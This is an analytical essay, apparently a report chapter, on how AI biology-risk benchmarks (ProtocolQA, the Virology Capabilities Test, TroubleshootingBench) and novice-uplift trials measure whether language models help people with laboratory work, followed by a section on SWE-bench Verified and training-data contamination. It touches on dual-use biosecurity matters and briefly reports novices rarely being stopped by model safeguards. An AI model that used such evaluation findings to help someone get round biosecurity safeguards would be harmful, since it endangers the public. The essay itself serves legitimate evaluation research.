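Epoch AI doubts that errors planted in this way resemble the ones people make. In a real kitchen, jam often turns out runny even though the recipe is good, because the fruit was overripe, or because the thermometer read too high and the cook stopped too early. Reading the recipe wouldn't reveal either fault, whereas in ProtocolQA the fault is in the text. Epoch AI also points out that a malicious user could look up the correct protocol. If the original is easy to find, a model that can reconstruct a missing line gives that user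 little help.

Ivanov (2024) tried to make the errors more lifelike in BioLP-Bench by adding harmless changes to a protocol alongside a mistake that would ruin the experiment. The model has to find that mistake, so it gets no credit for flagging everything unusual. Meta ran four openly available models on the benchmark, and the best, gpt-oss-120b, scored 25.0%. The answers are free text graded by another model, so part of the difficulty may come from the format.

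A more direct solution is to use real changes to protocols instead of invented errors. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a test from the software company Benchling that takes its items from edits scientists made to published protocols, so nobody has to guess what a realistic change looks like. However, the answer key is less definite, and graders have to award marks against a weighted list of criteria. Some edits also do not fix a failure, because scientists change protocols to suit their own equipment or to save time.

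### Taking away the options

OpenAI converted 108 of ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions to short-answer ones, keeping the planted errors. It considers the new version harder and more realistic. For comparison, 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test.

In June 2025, Epoch AI counted LAB-Bench among the tests that leading models had largely saturated in their multiple-choice form. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that every model OpenAI had tried on the open version scored below the median expert, who got 42%. The format probably explains most of the difference between these results, because the underlying problems are the same. A test-taker who has the options can check each one against the result described in the problem.

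Later models have scored only slightly higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 43.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 41.36% for Sol's successor, or 45.37% if every refusal counts as correct. With 108 questions, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, which is too wide to conclude that Astra is worse than Sol or that either differs from the median expert.

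OpenAI compares these scores with a higher mark of 54%, but it is unclear what that mark represents. The GPT-5 card calls it the consensus expert baseline, while the two later cards call it the performance of the 80th-percentile expert. A consensus pools the answers of a whole group, whereas the 80th percentile is the score of one person who did better than most of the group. On another of OpenAI's tests, the GPT-5 card reports a consensus of 80% and an 80th percentile of 63%. Readers need to know which figure the 54% is to judge whether models have caught up with a good scientist at ProtocolQA.

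The open version also does not address Epoch AI's second objection. The highest scorer in August 2025 was ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web. During that test, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating and checked the flagged cases by hand. Such precautions are necessary because a model that found the original protocol could locate the error by comparing the two texts, though a real user would be free to look up the protocol and make the same comparison.

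### Protocols from private notebooks

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to address the problem of published sources. Scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out protocols they had used themselves, and had to substantially change several steps of any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each protocol, each introducing a subtle or realistic mistake in how someone carried it out and describing how the experiment failed. After review by independent experts, the test had 52 protocols and 156 questions, all with short written answers. A separate group of 12 experts took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%.

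GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, and GPT-6 Astra also passed the experts' mark. So Sol did about as well on unpublished protocols as on published ones, while the second group of experts set a mark almost 18 points below the first group's. If models had done well on ProtocolQA because they had memorised the published protocols, their scores should have fallen when the source changed. The second group of experts plausibly did worse because many biologists have used the standard published protocols but have never seen a stranger's private version. The comparison is loose, however, because OpenAI changed the source, the kind of error and the panel at the same time.

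Sol scores below the expert bar on ProtocolQA (54%) and above the one on the other troubleshooting test (36.4%), which makes it harder to treat both tests as measures of the same ability. Messick would call this a question of convergent evidence. The higher bar on ProtocolQA explains some of the disagreement, since Sol's two scores are only 4.5 points apart. Whether Sol is better than an expert at troubleshooting therefore depends mostly on which experts took the test and what they were familiar with.

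Sol scored lower on TroubleshootingBench than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suggests that the test may be saturated and the difference noise. A test on which a leading model gets half the questions wrong is not saturated in the usual sense. If scores have stopped rising, it may be because some of the remaining questions have no answer that a reader could work out. For example, the protocol's owner may know that a failure came from poor mixing, but the description might fit three other causes equally well. In that case, the practical maximum would be well below 100%, and such questions would also partly explain the experts' low scores. OpenAI could check by asking graders how often a rejected answer was a reasonable diagnosis. Outsiders can't check because the protocols are private, which also keeps the test uncontaminated.

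### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit research organisation that works on catastrophic biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 (Götting et al.). Virologists who had doctorates or were close to finishing them wrote its 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories and reviewed one another's questions. They aimed for practical relevance and for answers that a web search would not turn up. They left out explicitly hazardous material, so the test covers methods and problems that matter to legitimate virologists as well as to a potential attacker.

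Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model must mark every true statement and no false one. SecureBio gave 36 expert virologists questions from their own specialities and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, and a virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. Götting and colleagues reported that o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, did better than 94% of the virologists.

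Scores have risen since then, and models that anyone can download now match the most advanced commercial models of a few months ago. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares thirteen such models on the 107 text-only questions in a revised, 279-question edition of the VCT. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107 questions. The table shows selected results from several developers.

| Model | Questions | Score (%) | Reported by |
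|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text and pictures | 42.0 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | Text and pictures | 41.4 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Text and pictures | 55.5 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Text and pictures | 55.8 | OpenAI |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Text only, earlier edition | 27.3 | Meta |
| gpt-oss-120b | Text only, earlier edition | 40.7 | Meta |
| Beam | Text only, revised edition | 52.0 | Reflection AI |
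| GLM-5.2 | Text only, revised edition | 56.4 | Reflection AI |

Small differences in this table mean little because the editions differ and 107 questions are too few to separate GLM-5.2 from Beam with any confidence. SecureBio's best result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 53.5%, two points below OpenAI's.

Refusals also complicate the newest result, because developers train models to decline some requests about dangerous biology, and a declined test question earns no mark. OpenAI found that Astra refused considerably more often than earlier models on some of its biology tests. If each refusal counts as a correct answer, Astra's VCT score rises from 55.8% to 63.1%. The higher figure is an upper bound, since Astra would surely have got some of those questions wrong, but it is the safer one to use when trying to rule out a capability.

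### All or nothing

The VCT's marking scheme makes its scores look lower than many readers would expect. Suppose that a question about the runny jam has five statements, and that a cook judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. She gets the mark only if all five judgements are right, and the chance of that is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

She would score about 33% averaged over many such questions, although she judges 80% of the statements correctly. With ten statements per question, she would score 11%.

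The same calculation also works in reverse. If every VCT question had five statements and the judgements were independent, the experts' average score of 22.1% would mean that they judged 74% of the statements correctly, and Astra's 55.8% would correspond to 89%. The model's score is two and a half times the experts', but the difference on individual statements would be 15 percentage points. The experts' 22% therefore doesn't show that virologists know little about virology.

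Independence is only a simplifying assumption. A cook who understands why the jam is runny will tend to get all five statements right, and one who misreads the situation will get several wrong. A cook who judges 80% of statements correctly would score 80% if she got all five wrong on the same questions, but zero if she got exactly one wrong on every question. The score therefore depends on how consistently a test-taker understands each case as well as on knowledge, so two test-takers with equal knowledge can get different scores.

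Meta's results show how much question format can affect scores. Meta and outside experts wrote a test of practical biological knowledge with 200 questions that have one correct answer and 100 that may have several. The four models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on the first set and between 28.7% and 42.2% on the second, and each model scored at least 31 percentage points lower on the second. Format may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets contain different questions. SecureBio also changed the VCT from single-answer questions to questions that may have several correct answers. OpenAI's earlier reports used a single-answer version, and OpenAI switched to the harder format on SecureBio's recommendation, so VCT scores from before and after the switch are not comparable.

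Strict marking makes guessing less effective. Someone who marks five statements at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right, compared with 1 in 4 on a WMDP question. Informed guessing also helps less, because a clue to one statement is not enough to get the mark. The drawback is that small accidents lower scores more. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template into their replies, which made the scoring program treat clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before marking. Without that correction, the scores would have included a good deal of what Messick calls irrelevant difficulty.

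All-or-nothing marking resembles laboratory work in one respect, since a single wrong step can ruin a long procedure. But a scientist with a failed experiment seldom has to judge every possible explanation correctly at once. She can test them one at a time, starting with the most likely. An adviser who is right about four explanations out of five would be very useful to her, but would often score zero on the VCT. The score may therefore understate how much a model could help a patient user.

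### What it means to beat the experts

The claim that models outscore virologists has impressed people more than any other result from these tests, and parts of it are well supported. The experts answered questions in their own specialities and could search the web, while the models had to answer everything. The result also helps to show that the answer key does not simply reflect the habits of whoever wrote the questions. Specialists agree with the key only 22% of the time, but models from several companies match it on about half the questions, which would be very unlikely if the answers were arbitrary. OpenAI describes the questions as fully held out, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, at least for its own models.

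The models' lead over experts also does not depend on having statements to choose from. In World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, models write their own answers to research problems. Biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3%. The questions are more about interpreting findings than fixing a failed experiment, so these scores support the VCT result only indirectly.

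The baseline measures what virologists do under test conditions, which is less than they can do. A virologist whose experiment has failed can spend a week on the problem, look through old notebooks and ask a colleague. Any limit on time or consultation lowers the baseline, while a model can produce many pages of reasoning in a few minutes. The gap between 63% for a good individual and 80% for a consensus of experts, on the OpenAI test mentioned above, suggests how much consultation alone could raise scores. The expert percentages also come from small groups, 36 people for the VCT and 12 for TroubleshootingBench, so replacing a few people could move the 80th percentile by several points.

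The choice of questions also affects what VCT scores show. The writers avoided questions that a search could answer, and most specialists do badly on the test. Ordinary laboratory failures often have dull causes, such as an old reagent or a mislabelled tube, and a model's lead on hard questions is weak evidence that it would think of them. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in the same format as the VCT, provides some evidence against this worry. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.0% on it, while the median expert scored below 33%. If experts do nearly as badly on routine questions as on obscure ones, the marking scheme probably explains much of their low score, and the obscurity of the questions explains less of it.

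A more serious limitation is that experts wrote the questions, while the user people worry about is a beginner. In a VCT question, a virologist has already chosen the observations that matter, described them in the right words and listed the possible explanations. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may not notice a problem until much later, and may then report only that something "looks funny", without details such as the materials, times and temperatures used. A good model might ask for these details, but it can't do so in the VCT because each question is a single exchange.

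The comparison with experts is therefore evidence about the advice models can give. Given a competent description of a laboratory problem, leading models judge statements about it more accurately on a test than most specialists do. This matters because few people can consult a specialist. The comparison does not establish whether a beginner could supply the description or act on the reply. Researchers have begun to study this by giving novices both the test and real laboratory work.

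### Written know-how and skilled hands

Epoch AI prefers the VCT to ProtocolQA partly because the VCT targets tacit knowledge. The term covers two kinds of knowledge that have very different consequences for AI. The first is know-how that is missing from books only because nobody has written it down. A jam-maker may know that a particular variety of plum needs less water than the recipe says, and she could explain this in a sentence. The second is bodily skill, which is harder to pass on. She may also know from the drag of the spoon that the jam is ready, but she could not convey that feeling in words to someone who has never stirred a pan.

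Any written test, including WMDP, can measure only the first kind. OpenAI's *Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting* test, made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions. The answers are meant to be obscure to anyone who has not tried the procedure or does not know the researchers concerned. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, scored 84.1% on it when refusals counted as correct. Meta also tests tacit knowledge with multiple-choice questions, though it describes such knowledge as skill gained by doing the work.

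SecureBio's results are the strongest evidence against the view that tacit knowledge will keep AI models from being useful to an attacker. Models do better than specialists on questions that specialists wrote from experience and that a search cannot answer. If this know-how passed only from colleague to colleague, a system trained mostly on text should do badly on them. Either the know-how is scattered through papers, manuals and online discussions and models can piece it together, or models can work it out from general principles. In both cases, the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse less than many people thought.

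That argument does not address hands-on skill, which sceptics regard as the main obstacle. In Epoch AI's account of their case, laboratory technique comes from practice, and neither multiple-choice tests nor trials in which people only write plans measure it. A beginner may carry out a step badly without knowing it and tell the model that they followed the instructions, and the model cannot correct an unreported error, however much it knows.

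Epoch AI thinks the sceptics may overstate their case. Virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses consider manual skill important, but do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. A good part of tacit knowledge is not physical, so high scores on tests like the VCT should still change the mind of anyone who was relying on tacit knowledge in general as a barrier. The VCT's images strengthen this point a little. Much of what looks like manual skill is visual skill, such as recognising that a sample looks wrong, and a model that can interpret photographs may be able to help a beginner with some of this. Reflection AI's text-only comparison leaves out the images.

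Robots might also do the hands-on work in place of people. In 2025, SecureBio tested whether models could get a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine task. A version of GPT-5 without the usual training to refuse scored 0.15, and a similar version of o3 scored 0.22, the same as the human baseline. o3 had scored almost twice as high as experts when answering the VCT's questions about laboratory work, but it did no better than the human baseline at getting the robot to do such work. Newer models may well do better.

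Experts on both sides of the dispute can explain the VCT scores, so more questions of the same kind are unlikely to settle it. SecureBio judged that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, such as experienced laboratory workers who know little about computing. These workers already have hands-on skill, so the example does not show what a model could do for someone without it. Epoch AI concluded that answering the sceptics would require physical trials in which people with and without a model attempt real laboratory work.

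## Two trials of novices working with AI models

Two studies published in February 2026 compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. Both used models available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025, but their results seem to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate on biology problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant difference between the two groups in how many people completed a series of laboratory tasks.

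| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main organisations | Scale AI (an American AI company) and SecureBio | Active Site (a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology) |
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Eight sets of problems on a computer | Five tasks in a physical laboratory |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Main measure | Accuracy of answers | Share of people who completed three core tasks |
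| Result with internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Result with models | Over 17% | 5.2% |

### Eight sets of problems on a computer

Six of the eight sets that Zhang and colleagues used consist of written questions, including questions from the VCT, LAB-Bench and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered them over two months. Each person alternated between working with and without models, which kept differences in ability between people from distorting the comparison. The other two sets contain longer problems that require programming. For these, the researchers recruited 47 people with a scientific or technical background who knew Python. They randomly assigned each person to work with or without models, usually on a single task.

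Novices without models could search the web but had to avoid AI-generated summaries. Novices with models could ask several models the same question and compare the replies. They could also use Google's Deep Research tool once an hour to search the web and write a report.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with about 22% for expert virologists. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has the same format, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts still scored higher than novices with models on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask a colleague.

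All-or-nothing marking makes the gain on the VCT look larger than the gain in accuracy on single statements. If every question had five statements and novices judged them independently, a score of 5.1% would mean that they judged 55% of statements correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a score of 27.7% would mean 77%. The VCT score rose more than fivefold, while accuracy on single statements would have risen by 22 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, counting how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the right answer, and novices with models did better on that too.

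The gain is too large and too consistent to be an accident of marking, but it is less clear how far it applies to other novices. Only ten people answered the written questions, so their answers, though numerous, are weak evidence of how much novices differ. Some participants, unlike most beginners, had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them. Most of those who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good results. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no model.

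### What the figure of 4.16 means

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, although the study's summary presents it as how many times more accurate the novices became. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are

*p* / (1 − *p*).

At an accuracy of 5%, the odds of a correct answer are 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a probability of 0.219/1.219 ≈ 0.18. That agrees with the reported accuracy of over 17%, since the 5% is rounded. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

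The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. For novices with 5% accuracy without models, that means an accuracy of 12% to 27% with them, which would be a substantial gain even at the low end.

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when both probabilities are small. If novices had answered half the questions correctly without models, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean that they answered 81% correctly with models, 1.6 times as many. This matters when comparing the two studies because Hong and colleagues report most of their results as risk ratios, which divide one group's success rate by the other's.

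The summary of Zhang and colleagues' study also states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But according to the detailed results, these participants gave no indication of difficulty. Someone who doesn't mention safeguards may have got past them easily, or may never have asked a question that triggered them.

### Models that score higher without a novice

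On several tests, models alone scored higher than novices using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Many novices would have done better by submitting a good model's answer unchanged.

Of the novices with models, 83.1% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, so blind trust does not explain their failures. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking an answer helps only if the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and novices without models answered only about 5% of these questions correctly.

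Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The novices could search the web and return to a question repeatedly, while the models had only the question, so the difference may not be due to human judgement. A few participants also found some of the questions posted online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers to that test early.

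Novices did no better with models on Long-Form Virology, one of the two sets of longer problems. They scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models helped less because all the novices were given the published paper on which the tasks were based. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and models sometimes refused to help.

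Four out of five novices with models got direct answers to key questions from them, and their submissions often contained text that a model had written. To the extent that novices passed on what a model told them, the study measured the model's test score again, reduced by whatever the novices failed to pass on. This is a real form of uplift if the task is to produce a written answer, but a novice cannot copy a laboratory technique in the same way.

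### Eight weeks in a laboratory

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, points out that high scores on written troubleshooting questions had not shown whether novices could use a model to do laboratory tasks they could not otherwise do. Hong and colleagues note that the few earlier studies of hands-on work were either brief or had at most ten participants.

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences, so the group was newer to laboratory work than to biology. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous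 requests.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing, joining pieces of DNA, making a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence. Together, the five tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but nothing in the trial could cause a serious disease. Participants received goals without instructions and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help or study at home.

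To guard against bias, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the work began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know whether a model had helped to produce them. In Miller's terms, the trial tests whether a novice advised by a model "shows how", one level above what the written tests measure.

### What nine completions can show

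Four of the 77 people who could use models completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. The risk ratio is (4/77)/(5/76) ≈ 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high.

The interval is wide because so few participants completed all three tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three is the product of the chances for each one, and that with so few completions, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

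Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people using the internet and 40.4% of people using models would finish. The actual rate with the internet was about a third of what they had assumed. They calculate that, at that rate, the trial had only 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.

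If models doubled the odds of finishing, the completion rate would rise from 6.6% to 12.3%, or nine or ten people out of 77. But with five completions in the internet group, the group with models needed at least 13 to pass the trial's significance test. A trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds 64% of the time, so the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that models had no effect.

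The result is still informative about large effects, since the trial had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. If the odds ratio had been 4.16, as in the computer-based study, about 23% of the people with models would have completed the sequence, which is 17 or 18 people instead of four. That corresponds to a risk ratio of 3.4, which is outside the trial's interval. Models very probably helped people less with completing the laboratory sequence than with answering questions.

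*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, taken before the results were known. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted that 12.0% of participants would complete the sequence with the internet and 27.0% with models. Both numbers were far too high, so the forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was. But the ratio between the two numbers, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval, so they may have been right about how much models would help in proportion.

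### Signs of a smaller effect

Hong and colleagues found results more favorable to models on individual tasks. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (*P* = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This second result deserves some caution, because people may drop out for reasons connected with how their work is going, and because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts.

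The cell-culture result corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of about 1.8. The odds ratio is the figure comparable to 4.16, and by that measure models helped with cell culture, but less than with the written questions.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and accounts for differences in participants' skill. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI models multiply the success rate by 1.42. If 20% of people would succeed with the internet, about 28% would succeed with AI models. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI models help at all is 85.5%.

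Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. But it uses far more of the data than an analysis of the nine completions alone, and the other statistical models they tried gave broadly similar pooled results.

They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The count was higher for people with models than for people without them at 21 of the steps. The exception was completing the DNA task. The estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

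A gain in partial progress could mean that people with models would have finished more often if they had had more time, or that models help beginners more with early steps than with later ones. The DNA task, where the lead disappeared at the last step, is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

### The wrong pieces of DNA

The DNA task was much harder than the planners had expected. In their calculations, they assumed that 58.5% of people would succeed with the internet and 85.5% with models, the largest percentage-point gain they expected on any core task. Of the 77 people with models, 12 (16%) succeeded. In the original records, 56 of the 60 people who had requested materials had requested the right ones, which suggested that people failed because they lacked manual skill.

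Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed those records with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. They found that many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, so a person could have ordered the right pieces and still used the wrong ones. They therefore used the participants' notebooks to establish which pieces and which method each person had used in the last attempt.

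| Stage of the DNA task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to work with models | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So only 29 of the 56 people had an approach that could have worked. Of the people who requested materials, 31 entered the laboratory with a plan that no one could have made work, and 17 had a workable plan but did not succeed. The success rate at the hands-on stage was 21% among the original 56 and 41% among the 29 with a workable approach.

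A person can choose the pieces and the method at a desk, and one would expect a language model to be most useful for this work. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with models made their first requests sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right things. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

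Models with expert-level scores on written tests gave novices bad advice on a problem that the models could have solved in writing. The benchmarks fell short partly because performance on test questions did not generalise to the questions people bring, and not only because written tests leave out practical skill. If the novices had received good advice and failed for lack of skill, the tests would still have measured advice well.

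Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% the most the success rate could be, but the figure needs further qualification. The 29 people who found a workable approach may have been more careful or more able than the rest, and the others might have failed in the laboratory even with the right pieces. If all 60 had started with a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That is a rough upper limit, and 35 people would still have failed.

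Rodriguez and colleagues also tested newer models and report that those of 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. They found that the mid-2025 models coped much less well with poorly written prompts, and conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. Their evidence concerns the models' advice, since no novices did the laboratory work with the newer models. SecureBio has a stake in the question because it made several of the written tests. Some of its staff, including one author of the reanalysis, have also argued that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak barrier to misuse, notably in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026). The counts from the notebooks do not depend on that view.

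### Explaining the gap between tests and laboratory

The oldest explanation is that written tests leave out skills that laboratory work requires. Some evidence from the trial supports this, as people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Tests that include pictures may also leave out some of these skills. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that benchmarks built from images selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results.

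Missing hand skill cannot be the whole explanation, though, because models would then have helped least with the most manual work. In the trial, the clearest benefit was in cell culture, which depends on clean technique and a practised eye. Models did not raise the number of successes in the DNA task, which begins with a problem on paper. Missing hand skill probably explains why many of the 17 people with a workable plan failed, but it cannot explain why another 31 had the wrong plan.

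Novices in the laboratory also had to describe their own problems, whereas experts had already written the problems out for the models on the written tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask next or may not recognise an incomplete reply. Two in five people with models never uploaded a picture, although one might have shown what they could not put into words. There may therefore have been a failure of elicitation, and better prompting might have brought out more of what the models could do.

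People who used models more heavily were no more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relation between the amount of use and the benefit. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, and people who are struggling tend to ask for more help, so the models could have helped heavy users even though those users did no better than others.

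*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) reports a medical trial in which people using language models did worse than the models did alone. In the trial, 1,298 members of the British public read descriptions of medical situations and were asked what the cause might be and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models alone were right about the kind of care to seek in 56.3% of cases, and people using them in fewer than 44.2%.

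The medical tasks required no manual skill, so the loss must have occurred in the conversation or in what people did with it. Participants often left out details the model needed, and they did not always adopt its correct suggestions. The drop was larger than in Zhang and colleagues' study, where novices with models still did far better than novices without them. One likely reason is that Zhang's novices had a precisely worded question to pass on, while the medical participants had to play a patient and decide what to mention, which is closer to the position of a novice in a laboratory.

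Wrong advice does more harm when the user cannot detect it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with access to models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain of an answer. A confident mistake on a written test loses one mark, but in a laboratory it can waste days, because the experiment has to run before anyone sees that it has failed, and even then the cause may be unclear. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

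For the DNA task, wrong advice from the models and poor questions from the novices together explain more of the failures than lack of manual skill does. The two causes are hard to separate, because a model that handles vague prompts badly gives its worst advice to the people least able to notice. Better models could reduce both problems at once, but a higher score on expert-written questions would not show whether they had.

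The trial's short duration probably lowered the success rate in both groups. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, some tasks opened only later in the schedule, and nobody could start making the virus before succeeding at cell culture. A determined person outside the trial could work longer, read at night and ask for help. Other conditions made the work easier than it would be outside the trial. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, were given their materials, and worked on separate tasks, some simplified, without having to use the product of one in the next. Hong and colleagues therefore advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate or as evidence that a novice could complete such a project alone.

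## SWE-bench Verified, a test whose takers had trained on the material

Programming is easier to test realistically than laboratory work, because a model can do the whole job on a computer and other programs can check the result. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 such jobs, each requiring the model to repair a fault in real software. The model works on the software directly, without a novice who might leave out a detail or misunderstand the reply. The test belongs at "shows how" on Miller's scale, so it avoids many of the objections to written questions. Its weakness is that the faults and their repairs were already on the internet, in the same places where developers collect text to train their models.

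### Repairing a real fault

Each task is based on a fault in one of 12 open-source Python packages that someone reported on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, and that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix. For example, if a user reported that a calendar program put 29 February on the wrong weekday, the model would have to find the lines responsible in the program's files and change them.

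The model gets credit only if its code passes two sets of hidden tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the original repair, and they catch changes that fix the fault but break something else.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking catastrophic risks, had a category for model autonomy. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), completing software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" level in that category, and OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests to track that level. The company conceded that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of it. Inferring that a model can act independently over weeks because it can fix a described bug in a tidy package requires a good deal of what Kane calls extrapolation.

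OpenAI built the Verified set because it thought the original SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks, understated models' abilities. To pass one task, a program had to display a warning in the exact words that programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one found a serious flaw. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the 500 tasks in the Verified set. Some of the rise may reflect easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

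In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that the internet text used to train models probably included the tasks, because the benchmark's material came from public pages.

### Faults that pull in opposite directions

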